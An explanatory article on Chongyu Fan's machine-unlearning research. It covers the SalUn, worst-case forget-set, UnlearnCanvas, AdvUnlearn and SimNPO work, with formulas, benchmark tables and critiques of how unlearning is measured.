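# Chongyu Fan's research on machine unlearning for safer generative models

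## Who Chongyu Fan is and what machine unlearning tries to do

Machine unlearning changes a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data or the ability to produce chosen content. The field grew out of data-protection law. European rules give people a "right to be forgotten", but if a company has trained a model on someone's photographs, deleting the files may not fully satisfy a request, because training has already spread their effect over millions of numerical weights. Researchers have since used the same techniques for other purposes, such as repairing models that an attacker has corrupted with poisoned training data and stopping image generators and language models from producing harmful material.

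Chongyu Fan is a doctoral student in computer science at Michigan State University who has worked on unlearning since 2023. He started with image classifiers and generators, then moved to language models, where the content to remove includes hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry.

### Career and publications

Fan finished a bachelor's degree in robotics at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan in June 2024 and began his PhD later that year. His homepage also lists an internship as a research scientist at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, from May to August 2025. His supervisor is Sijia Liu, whose OPTML (optimization and trustworthy machine learning) Group aims in the long term to make AI systems scalable and trustworthy. A short profile by the funder Schmidt Sciences, *Sijia Liu*, lists unlearning for vision and language models first among Liu's research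 subjects.

Fan's first unlearning paper predates his first degree. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, presented a method for both image classifiers and image generators in October 2023, eight months before he graduated. (The Liu in that byline is Jiancheng Liu, not the supervisor, who appears last.) Four unlearning papers now carry Fan's name in first place, and he shares the lead on each of them with at least one equal contributor:

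- *SalUn*, a spotlight paper at ICLR 2024, with Jiancheng Liu.
- *Challenging Forgets*, on the training examples that are hardest to unlearn, at ECCV 2024, again with Jiancheng Liu.
- *Simplicity Prevails*, which introduced the language-model method SimNPO, at NeurIPS 2025, with Jiancheng Liu and Licong Lin.
- *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, on keeping removed knowledge from coming back, at ICML 2025, with Jinghan Jia.

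ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML are the main machine-learning conferences, and ECCV is a leading one in computer vision. Fan's online CV also lists two NeurIPS 2024 papers on image generators with other lead authors: *UnlearnCanvas*, a set of stylised images for testing unlearning methods, and a paper on making concept erasure robust to adversarial prompts. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) deals with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Sensitive information can remain in that reasoning after it has been removed from the answer. Changsheng Wang is the first author listed on the published paper, although Fan includes it among his own first-author work on his homepage.

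In work on efficient reasoning, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed *CyclicReflex*, which cyclically raises and lowers the chance that a reasoning model writes words such as "wait" and "but". Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied optimisers, the algorithms that turn error signals into changes to a model's weights, in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, which did not cover unlearning. Fan's GitHub profile still lists unlearning as one of his two main interests.

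His views on the subject are public almost entirely through co-authored papers, so it is safer to read them as the group's positions than as his alone. He does not appear to have given interviews or published essays about unlearning. The closest thing to a talk is a 14-slide deck that Fan and colleagues prepared for SalUn's appearance at ICLR 2024. It mostly condenses the paper, and its last slide lists the method's limitations in two phrases, "limited scope" and "fine-grained masking methods". An appendix to the paper gives a little more detail, with the authors cautioning that their evidence covers only vision, that language would need further study, and that the effect of unlearning on fairness, privacy and security "demands careful consideration".

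### Two aims under one name

The slides define unlearning as eliminating undesirable data influence "and associated model capabilities", while keeping the model useful. That definition joins two aims.

One aim of machine unlearning is to remove the influence of particular data, for example when a person withdraws consent or a rights holder objects. The model should end up as though it had never been trained on those examples, but it may keep every skill it had. The other aim is to remove a harmful ability, such as drawing nude figures on request or explaining how to culture a pathogen. Here it hardly matters which training examples gave the model the ability.

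Either can succeed without the other. A classifier that has lost all trace of one photograph of a ship will still recognise ships, very probably including the one in that photograph. A developer could also remove every document about a dangerous procedure from the training data, and the language model might still piece the procedure together from ordinary textbooks. A seminar abstract from Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, makes the same distinction, calling the unlearning of knowledge in language models "significantly different from unlearning for privacy".

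Fan and his co-authors treated the two problems together. In *SalUn*, they observed that earlier researchers had described the image-generator problem as "concept erasing" or "learning to forget", outside the unlearning literature, and argued that unlearning provides a systematic framework for it. Their argument is reasonable as far as the training method is concerned, since both problems require some examples to forget, others to protect, and a training procedure that balances them. The difficulty is in deciding whether the procedure has worked.

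### Exact and approximate unlearning

Let $D$ be the full training set. The forget set $D_f$ contains the examples whose influence on the model should be removed, and the retain set $D_r$ contains those on which the model should keep performing well. In data removal, $D_r$ is everything in $D$ outside $D_f$.

The obvious way to remove the influence of $D_f$ is to train a new model from scratch on $D_r$. The literature calls this Retrain and treats it as the gold standard, because a model that never received the forget set cannot carry any influence from it. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. In *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) therefore define unlearning as exact when the unlearned model's weights follow the same distribution as the weights of a model trained without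 the forget set.

Retraining a large model for every request takes too much computation to be practical. Even in the small classification experiment in *SalUn*, Retrain took 182 passes over the data and about 43 minutes, while most of the faster methods took under four minutes. These faster methods are forms of approximate unlearning, which briefly updates the existing model to try to bring it close to Retrain, with no guarantee of success. Certified methods provide a mathematical bound on the removed data's remaining influence, but they rely on assumptions about the data, the model or the algorithm that are hard to meet in practice. Fan works on approximate unlearning, where the evidence comes from measurements rather than proof, so the conclusions depend heavily on which measurements are chosen.

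### The forget loss and the retain loss

Most approximate methods, Fan's included, minimise a sum of two terms over the model's weights $\theta$:

$$L(\theta) = \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model no longer shows the unwanted behavior on the forget set. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary training loss on examples worth keeping. The positive number $\lambda$ weights the retain loss relative to the forget loss. If $\lambda$ is too small, the update damages the rest of the model, and if it is too large, the model forgets little.

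Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent is the simplest. Ordinary training of a classifier lowers the cross-entropy, which for one image is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Each step moves the weights a little way against the gradient of that loss. Gradient ascent reverses the sign and moves them along it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{CE}(\theta; D_f)$$

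Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\ell_{CE}$ is the average cross-entropy on the forget set. The forget loss in the general objective is the training loss with a minus sign. Because $-\log p$ grows without limit as $p$ falls towards zero, the procedure has no natural stopping point. In its plain form it also has no retain term. *SalUn* reports that when this procedure was used to remove one whole class from a classifier, the model got 99.91% of the forgotten images wrong, but its accuracy on the images it was supposed to keep dropped to 38.92%.

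Random relabelling avoids the runaway loss. It gives each image in the forget set a random wrong label, such as "truck" for a frog, and then trains in the normal direction, lowering a cross-entropy loss that cannot fall below zero. On the same class-removal task, relabelling left accuracy on the retained images at 99.92%, but it forgot less thoroughly, with the model misclassifying 89.33% of the forgotten images. *SalUn* builds on relabelling, adds a retain term, and restricts which weights the update can change.

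### Why the right score can be 5%

For classifiers, the papers report four main measures. Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of the forget set that the unlearned model gets wrong. Remaining accuracy is its accuracy on the retain set, and test accuracy is its accuracy on images that were not in the training data. The MIA score is the share of the forget set that a membership inference attack classifies as not used in training. The attack uses a detector that predicts from a model's outputs whether an example was in the model's training set.

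A higher UA is not necessarily better for data removal, and the main classification experiment in *SalUn* shows why. The authors trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. They then picked 10% of the training images at random as the forget set and compared several methods with Retrain, averaging over ten trials. Four of the rows appear below, including fine-tuning on the retain set as an example of a very gentle method. All figures except those in the last column are percentages.

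| Method | UA | MIA score | Remaining accuracy | Test accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 5.24 | 12.88 | 100.00 | 94.26 | 43.29 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.63 | 2.70 | 99.88 | 94.06 | 2.37 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.69 | 1.70 | 99.50 | 94.01 | 0.13 |
| Random relabelling | 7.61 | 37.36 | 99.67 | 92.83 | 2.64 |

Retrain was never trained on the forgotten images, yet it misclassifies only 5.24% of them. This is close to its 5.74% error on test images (94.26% accuracy) because both sets are new to it, and it learned to recognize a frog, for example, from thousands of other frog images. The target for UA in this experiment is therefore about 5%. A method that scored 100% would have trained the model to misclassify those particular images, so the forgotten data would still be affecting its behavior.

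The target UA depends on how difficult the task is. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Retrain misclassifies 26.47% of the forgotten images, against a test error of 25.87%. On Tiny ImageNet the figures are 36.40% and 36.33%. A UA of 26% would be about right on CIFAR-100, too low on Tiny ImageNet and far too high on CIFAR-10.

Gradient ascent and fine-tuning both fall well short of the CIFAR-10 target. Their UA is below 1%, so the models still classify the forgotten images almost as reliably as images they trained on. Gradient ascent also wrecked the model in the class-removal test, so its effects vary widely between tasks. Random relabelling does much better on UA, but its MIA score is nearly three times Retrain's. If the detector relies on the model's confidence, as such detectors commonly do, relabelling may have lowered that confidence on many images without changing the model's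 top answer.

The MIA score is of little use as an absolute measure of privacy. None of the forgotten images were in Retrain's training set, so a perfect detector would score 100% on Retrain's row. The actual score is 12.88%, which means the detector wrongly takes about seven in eight of these images for training data. The score can still show whether a method's output resembles Retrain's, so the authors judge methods by their average distance from Retrain across all four measures. That average can also mislead, because fine-tuning, which barely forgets anything, comes out closer to Retrain (3.78 points) than random relabelling does (7.15 points).

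### When the target is close to 100%

If the forget set is instead a whole class, such as every airplane image in CIFAR-10, Retrain has no examples from which to learn that label and never predicts it. Its UA is therefore 100%.

Concept erasure, which stops an image generator from producing a subject, style or kind of content, has a similar target. UA here is the share of generated images that no longer show the forgotten class, according to a separate image classifier. When the aim is to remove nudity, UA should be as close to 100% as possible. A score of 5%, which is about right for the random CIFAR-10 images, would mean that the generator still produced nudity in 95% of images. UA is not enough on its own here either, because a generator that produced only noise would also score 100%. Researchers therefore report image quality on the content they meant to keep.

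Retrain is usually left out. Fan and his co-authors ran it for a small generator trained on CIFAR-10, where it took 80,000 training steps, compared with 1,000 for their own method. They omitted it for Stable Diffusion, the widely used text-to-image model, because it required too much computation.

Cost is only part of the problem with retraining. For their nudity experiment, the authors used Stable Diffusion to generate 800 images from the prompt "a photo of a nude person" as the forget set, and another 800 of clothed people as the retain set. None of those images were in the original training data, so retraining without them would leave the model's ability to draw nudity intact. A true equivalent of Retrain would mean finding and removing every relevant image in a web-scale collection, and even then the new model might produce passable nudes based on medical drawings, classical sculpture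 and swimwear.

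## 2023 to 2024: removing data and concepts from image models

SalUn (saliency unlearning) changes only about half of a model's weights and freezes the rest. Fan and colleagues started from evidence that large networks are partly modular, so some groups of weights can change without much effect on the others. If this holds for unlearning, updating only the weights that matter most for the data to be forgotten should do less damage elsewhere in the model.

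### How SalUn works

The method first computes the gradient of the ordinary training loss on the forget set, using the original weights $\theta_o$. The gradient holds one number per weight, and the size of that number shows how strongly the loss would respond if the weight moved slightly. SalUn turns these sizes into a mask of ones and zeros:

$$m_S = \mathbb{1}\left(\left|\nabla_\theta \ell_f(\theta; D_f)\big|_{\theta=\theta_o}\right| \ge \gamma\right)$$

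A weight gets a 1 if its gradient size is at or above the threshold $\gamma$, and a 0 otherwise. The authors usually set $\gamma$ to the median, so half the weights get a 1. The unlearned model is then

$$\theta_u = \theta_o + m_S \odot \Delta\theta$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the update and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Wherever the mask is 0, the weight keeps its original value. SalUn computes the mask once, before any unlearning starts.

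The second stage is random relabelling with a retain term. For a classifier, SalUn minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f,\; y'\neq y}\left[\ell_{CE}(\theta_u; x, y')\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\left[\ell_{CE}(\theta_u; x, y)\right]$$

Here $y'$ is a random wrong label for the image $x$, and $\alpha$ weights the retain term. This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that the mask multiplies every gradient step.

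Image generators such as Stable Diffusion have no labels to swap. They are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until an image appears. During training, the model receives an image $x_t$ with noise $\epsilon$ mixed in, along with a text prompt $c$, and it has to predict the noise. Its prediction is $\epsilon_\theta(x_t|c)$. SalUn's version of relabelling pairs the prompt to forget, $c$, with a different prompt, $c'$:

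$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_{\theta_u}(x_t|c') - \epsilon_{\theta_u}(x_t|c)\right\|_2^2\right] + \beta\,\ell_{MSE}(\theta_u; D_r)$$

The first term falls as the model's predictions for the two prompts converge. In the nudity experiment, the model learned to treat a request for a nude person as a request for a clothed one. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, is the usual squared error in noise prediction on the retain set.

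The choice of which weights to freeze seems to matter. With a random half frozen instead, a small generator that was supposed to forget airplanes sometimes produced pure noise for that prompt, and its images of other classes got worse. The share of weights frozen matters too. At 10%, the generator forgot airplanes but lost image quality, and at 90% it still produced airplanes. Freezing half worked reasonably well in most tests, though larger forget sets required freezing more.

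### How close SalUn comes to Retrain

The CIFAR-10 results below are percentages, apart from the last row, which gives the average distance from Retrain in percentage points.

| Measure | Retrain, 10% forgotten | SalUn, 10% forgotten | Retrain, 50% forgotten | SalUn, 50% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA | 5.24 | 2.85 | 7.91 | 7.75 |
| MIA score | 12.88 | 14.39 | 19.29 | 16.99 |
| Remaining accuracy | 100.00 | 99.62 | 100.00 | 94.28 |
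| Test accuracy | 94.26 | 93.93 | 91.72 | 89.29 |
| Average gap | 0 | 1.15 | 0 | 2.65 |

SalUn had the smallest average gap in both settings. At 10%, the next best method was $\ell_1$-sparse unlearning, with a gap of 2.26. It fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing many weights towards zero. At 50%, the next best was boundary expanding, a relabelling method like SalUn, with a gap of 3.72.

The paper's abstract reports a closer match to retraining, "a 0.2% gap compared to exact unlearning". That figure matches only the difference in UA when half the data was forgotten, where SalUn scored 7.75% and Retrain 7.91%. In the same experiment, SalUn's remaining accuracy was 5.72 points below Retrain's, so the model misclassified about one in seventeen of the images it was supposed to keep.

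With 10% of the data forgotten, adding the mask to random relabelling cut its average gap of 7.15 points by 6. Almost all of the reduction came from the MIA score, which fell from 37.36% to 14.39%. UA got no closer to its target, moving from about 2.4 points too high to about 2.4 points too low. The mask barely helped gradient ascent, where the average gap fell only from 4.12 to 4.06 points.

### Erasing concepts from image generators

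For image generators, the authors measured quality with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network called Inception converts each picture into a list of features, and FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features in a reference set and a generated set:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

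Lower is better, but values from experiments with different image sets are not comparable.

The main test was to make Stable Diffusion forget one class at a time from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes including churches, parachutes and golf balls. SalUn's UA averaged 99.82%, against 99.40% for Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), an earlier method that steers the model's noise predictions away from the unwanted concept. Forget-Me-Not, another concept-erasure method, averaged 42.54%. Average FID on the other classes was 1.22 for SalUn and 1.49 for ESD. SalUn's lead over ESD was narrow, and ESD erased golf balls slightly more completely.

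The SalUn paper tested nudity removal with prompts from I2P, a public collection of inappropriate image prompts, and ran a nudity detector over the generated images. SalUn produced the fewest detections in every category of body part, with ESD second. However, people might plausibly type these prompts, and nobody had tuned them to defeat the unlearned model.

### Searching for the worst forget set

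The classification results above all come from tests on randomly chosen forget sets. Real deletion requests are not random, and a method that does well on average might fail badly on particular images. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for the forget set of a given size on which unlearning is least effective.

They wrote the search as two nested optimisation problems. Each training example $z_i$ gets a variable $w_i$, equal to 1 if the example is in the forget set and 0 if not, and exactly $m$ of these variables must equal 1. The inner problem unlearns whatever set $w$ picks out:

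$$\theta_u(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \left[-w_i\,\ell(\theta; z_i) + (1-w_i)\,\ell(\theta; z_i)\right]$$

This raises the training loss $\ell$ on the forget set and lowers it on everything else. The outer problem then chooses $w$ so that the unlearned model still does well on the examples it was meant to forget:

$$\min_w \sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta_u(w); z_i) + \gamma\|w\|_2^2$$

The last term, in which $\gamma$ is now a small constant rather than SalUn's threshold, keeps the search stable.

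What makes this expensive is that $w$ affects the outer loss in two ways. It decides which losses go into the sum, and it also changes the unlearned model itself. Following the second effect through every training step would require second derivatives for millions of weights. The authors avoid this by using sign-based steps in the inner problem:

$$\theta_j = \theta_{j-1} - \beta\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_\theta \ell_{MU}(\theta_{j-1}; w)\right)$$

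Here $\ell_{MU}$ is the inner objective, $\beta$ is the step size, and each weight moves up or down by the same fixed amount. A tiny change in $w$ almost never flips a sign, so the path of the weights stays the same. The derivative of $\theta_u$ with respect to $w$ is therefore zero, which removes the computationally demanding term. The algorithm unlearns the current set, shifts $w$ towards examples whose loss is still low, and repeats, usually settling within 20 rounds. Swapping many images at once would change the unlearned model, and the search accounts for that only by running the inner problem again.

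On CIFAR-10, the search found sets that even Retrain classified correctly without having trained on them. With 10% of the data removed, Retrain misclassified 5.28% of a random forget set but 0.00% of the worst-case one. The search also found a set as large as 34% of the training data that a model trained on the other 66% classified perfectly.

### Why relabelling fails on easy images

SalUn's average gap to Retrain rose from 1.89 points on random forget sets to 24.51 on worst-case ones. Nearly all of the increase came from the MIA score, which was 96.43% for SalUn and 0.00% for Retrain on the worst-case sets.

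Much of the reason is that the worst-case images are largely redundant. Classifiers trained on everything except those images were about as accurate as classifiers trained on small, representative sets chosen by specialised methods. In a collection of celebrity photographs used to predict hair colour, where blond hair and being female tend to go together, the search picked many blond women, who are easy for a model to classify.

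An ordinary picture of a frog in the forget set may have hundreds of similar frogs in the retain set. Retrain still classifies it as a frog, so confidently that the membership detector classifies the picture as training data, which is why Retrain's MIA score is zero. Relabelling trains the model to classify this frog as a truck, while the retain term trains it to classify the similar ones as frogs. SalUn's UA on the worst-case set was only 0.96%, so relabelling had probably lowered the model's confidence rather than changed its predictions, as it had on random sets.

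Fan and colleagues call an MIA score of 96.43% a "false sense of unlearning effectiveness", though it could be mistaken for a sign of excellent privacy. A model with this score might even harm privacy, because someone who noticed that it was strangely unsure about an ordinary picture of a frog could guess that someone had asked for that picture to be deleted.

### Does "worst-case" mean hardest to unlearn?

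An appendix to *Challenging Forgets* reverses the search to find the "easiest" forget set, on which Retrain misclassifies 43.18% of the images. The table gives average gaps to Retrain, in percentage points, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data forgotten.

| Method | Random set | "Worst-case" set | "Easiest" set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 2.00 | 1.37 | 9.10 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 4.36 | 0.08 | 27.24 |
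| $\ell_1$-sparse | 2.31 | 1.72 | 10.48 |
| Random relabelling | 4.38 | 24.88 | 11.40 |
| SalUn | 1.89 | 24.51 | 11.94 |

Fine-tuning only the last layer barely changes a model, yet on the worst-case set it matches Retrain almost perfectly because there was very little to undo. On the "easiest" set, the same method is 27 points away from Retrain. The labels "worst-case" and "easiest" describe how many forgotten images the model gets wrong after unlearning, not how much work it takes to match the retrained model.

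Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, took up the second question a few months later. They used a memorization score, which for a training example $i$ with image $x_i$ and label $y_i$ is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus i)}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

The first probability is the chance that a model trained by algorithm $A$ on all the data classifies the example correctly, and the second is the chance when that example is left out. A typical picture of a frog scores near zero because the model classifies it correctly either way, while a mislabelled or very odd picture scores high. For low-scoring examples, the original model already behaves like the retrained one, so unlearning is "unnecessary or trivial". Zhao and colleagues found that, for most algorithms, unlearning is harder when the forget set is more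 memorized. By this account, Fan's worst-case images are among the easiest to unlearn, because Retrain classifies them perfectly without training on them. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) notes that using the score in practice takes a lot of computation.

The same study also tested SalUn independently of Fan's group. Zhao and colleagues built forget sets of 3,000 images with different degrees of "entanglement", meaning how much they overlapped with the retain set in the model's internal representation. Every method did worse as entanglement rose, but SalUn and plain random relabelling did very poorly when it was high. Zhao and colleagues hypothesise that forcing one image into a wrong class also pushes its close neighbours in the retain set into wrong classes. Their measure used only accuracy on the forget,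 retain and test sets, so the membership detector alone cannot explain the weakness of relabelling. The evidence on the cause is less direct. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) argues that studies of this kind changed the data while holding the model fixed, and so did not separate the effect of entanglement in the model from that of other factors.

Fan's worst-case sets show that deleting data may not remove an ability. A developer can delete a third of a training set, retrain from scratch, and still get a model that handles every deleted image correctly. Fan and coauthors suggest rethinking whether retraining is the right definition of "exact" unlearning. Retraining is probably still the right definition for privacy requests, but not for harmful abilities. In a related experiment, they searched 100 combinations of object and painting style for the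 ten prompts hardest to erase from Stable Diffusion. After unlearning those prompts with ESD, the model still produced pictures such as horses in the style of Van Gogh, although erasing ten random prompts had worked.

### UnlearnCanvas

An image model that has unlearned Van Gogh's style should still be able to draw horses, but earlier evaluations rarely measured such side effects thoroughly. In *UNLEARNCANVAS*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built a dataset to measure them. They collected 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object and converted every photograph into 60 artistic styles, giving 24,000 stylised images, each labelled by object and style. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the dataset, used each of nine unlearning methods to erase one style or object at a time, and used a classifier to identify what the model drew afterwards.

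The scores for SalUn and ESD, in percent, show a trade-off that the Imagenette test had largely missed.

| Measure | SalUn | ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting a style: UA | 86.26 | 98.58 |
| Accuracy on other styles | 90.39 | 80.97 |
| Accuracy on objects | 95.08 | 93.96 |
| Forgetting an object: UA | 86.91 | 92.15 |
| Accuracy on other objects | 96.35 | 55.78 |
| Accuracy on styles | 99.59 | 44.23 |

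SalUn forgot less than ESD but did far less damage, especially when the target was an object. Its UA had been near-perfect on Imagenette, but here roughly one image in seven still showed the erased style or object. SalUn's UA fell to 42.21% when the target was a combination of style and object, such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh, and the model had to keep other dogs and other Van Goghs. ESD reached 91.42% on such combinations, but its accuracy on other objects in the same style dropped to 4.88%.

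Zhang and colleagues also erased six styles one after another. With some methods, styles that the model had apparently forgotten began to reappear as later requests came in, which suggests that the model had never really lost the ability to produce them. Adversarial prompts, which an attacker designs to make an unlearned model produce the erased content, provided further evidence of this, reducing UA to below 60% for all nine methods.

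### AdvUnlearn

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tried to make erasure withstand these prompts. (Yimeng Zhang led this work, while Yihua Zhang led UnlearnCanvas.) Their method, AdvUnlearn, uses adversarial training, a technique from image classification. It alternates between finding a prompt that makes the current model produce the forbidden content and updating the model so that this prompt no longer works.

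Applied directly to ESD, the idea came at a high price. The attack success rate on nudity prompts fell from 73.24% to 43.48%, but FID rose from 18.18 to 26.48, compared with 16.70 for the original Stable Diffusion. The fix had two parts. The authors first added a retain term that penalises any change in the model's predictions on harmless prompts $\tilde{c}$:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{c}}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t|\tilde{c}) - \epsilon_{\theta_o}(x_t|\tilde{c})\right\|_2^2\right]$$

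They used 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object]", after a language model had filtered out any related to the erased concept. FID recovered to 19.88, but the attack success rate rose again to 64.79%.

The second change was to train Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, instead of the UNet, the larger network that removes the noise. ESD normally alters the UNet. Moving AdvUnlearn to the text encoder lowered the attack success rate to 21.13%, with an FID of 19.34. The retain term was essential here, because applying ESD to the text encoder without it cut attack success to 3.52% but raised FID to 59.10.

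The final comparison includes SalUn. The CLIP score measures how well pictures match their prompts, and higher is better.

| Model | Nudity: attack success | Nudity: FID | Nudity: CLIP score | Church: attack success | Church: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 100% | 16.70 | 0.311 | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | 73.24% | 18.18 | 0.302 | 60% | 20.95 |
| SalUn | below 21.13% | 33.62 | 0.287 | 62% | 17.38 |
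| AdvUnlearn | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 | 6% | 18.06 |

SalUn resisted the attack on nudity better than any other method in the comparison, including AdvUnlearn, although it was not trained to do so. But its FID was twice that of the original model. When the target was churches, SalUn's image quality stayed close to the original, but the attack succeeded 62% of the time. Plausibly, the nudity version was robust because it had damaged the generator more broadly, not because it had removed nudity more precisely. AdvUnlearn balances robustness and image quality better overall, though its CLIP score is only very slightly better than SalUn's.

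AdvUnlearn's robustness depends on the attack. An attack that works on the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of its wording succeeded 39.44% of the time on nudity and 36% on churches. Training is also slow, taking nearly 22 hours on a single graphics card (1,000 steps at about 79 seconds each). A faster variant takes 12 seconds per step, with an attack success rate of 28.87%.

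Zhang and colleagues present the trained text encoder as a plug-in for other generators. It lowered attack success from 95.74% to 16.20% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the version they trained on, but only from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper, a more distant model. But the UNet can still generate everything it could before, so anyone running the model on their own computer could undo the protection by putting the original text encoder back.

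## 2024: SimNPO, a simpler unlearning loss for language models

In October 2024 Fan's group turned from images to text. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed SimNPO, a loss that makes a language model forget chosen answers or passages. It simplifies an earlier loss called negative preference optimization (NPO). Three of NPO's four authors, Ruiqi Zhang, Licong Lin and Song Mei, also worked on SimNPO.

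A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If $y$ is an answer of $|y|$ tokens to a question $x$, the probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y|x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t|x, y_{<t})$$

Unlearning lowers this sum for answers in the forget set, while a retain loss keeps it high for other answers.

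### Why gradient ascent wrecks a language model

As with classifiers, gradient ascent on a language model minimises a quantity with no lower bound, in this case $\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$. It also gives an answer the same weight whether the model can still produce it or has already unlearned it. An answer about one author consists largely of words that the model uses in all its other answers, so unlearning it damages those too. In one of the tests described below, gradient ascent cut the model's general utility score from 0.62 to zero.

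### Negative preference optimization

NPO adapts direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one dispreferred. NPO keeps only the dispreferred answers and takes them from the forget set. Its loss for one example is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, which is the model before unlearning, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The positive number $\beta$ controls how soon the loss levels off. The loss is never negative and approaches zero as the answer becomes much less likely than it was under the reference model.

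The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$ multiplied by a weight:

$$w_\theta(x,y) = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y|x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y|x)^\beta + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^\beta}$$

As the answer's probability falls below its starting value, the weight shrinks towards zero and NPO stops lowering the probability further. This makes NPO much more stable than gradient ascent.

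### Reference model bias

Fan and colleagues traced two faults in NPO to the reference model, and called the underlying problem "reference model bias".

One fault is that NPO weights easy and hard examples poorly. An example's weight depends only on how far the answer's probability has fallen relative to its starting value. An answer the model had memorized and one it had barely learned get the same weight after the same relative fall, even though the memorized answer is still far more likely. NPO can therefore keep giving weight to answers the model has already forgotten while reducing the weight on answers it has not.

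To test this, the authors trained a model on only half of a forget set and then unlearned both halves. They measured forget quality, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the model's behaviour on the forget set is closer to Retrain's. NPO scored 0.00 on the memorised half and 0.47 on the other, while SimNPO scored 0.70 on both. In a separate test of answer length, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half. According to the authors, long answers are easier to unlearn because models tend to produce them at lower quality.

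The other fault appears at the start of training, when the model being unlearned is identical to the reference model. Since $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the weight is 1 for every example, and NPO's first steps are the same as gradient ascent. By the time the weights begin to fall, the model may already have lost some of its general ability. In the paper's experiments, NPO caused a larger early drop in utility than SimNPO.

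### How SimNPO works

Simply deleting $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ from the weight would leave a constant, which is gradient ascent again. The authors instead borrowed from SimPO (simple preference optimization), a method that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. They replaced NPO's $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ with $(\beta/|y|)\log\pi_\theta$:

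$$\ell_{\mathrm{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \gamma\right)$$

The margin $\gamma$ makes the standard for forgetting stricter. The authors normally set it to zero, because larger values reduced the model's utility. With $\gamma=0$, the weight on the gradient-ascent term becomes

$$w'_\theta(x,y) = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}}{1+\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}$$

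Suppose $\beta = 2.5$ and the tokens in an answer have an average log-probability of −0.1, which is a probability of roughly 90% per token. Then $\pi_\theta^{\beta/|y|} = e^{-0.25} \approx 0.779$, and the first fraction is about 0.876. Dividing by the length gives a weight of 0.088 for a 10-token answer and 0.018 for a 50-token one. The last row of the table shows an answer with a lower probability per token.

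| Answer | NPO weight at the start | SimNPO weight at the start | SimNPO weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, average log-probability −0.1 | 1 | 0.088 | 0.88 |
| 50 tokens, average log-probability −0.1 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.88 |
| 10 tokens, average log-probability −1 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.15 |

The last column matters because the gradient of a 50-token answer is the sum of fifty terms, so under NPO a long answer starts with a much larger total gradient than a short one. SimNPO removes this imbalance. From the first step, it also gives less weight to answers that the model barely knows.

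Dividing by length seems to account for much of the improvement. As $\beta$ approaches zero, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent weighted by $1/|y|$, and even this version made models forget much better than unweighted gradient ascent did.

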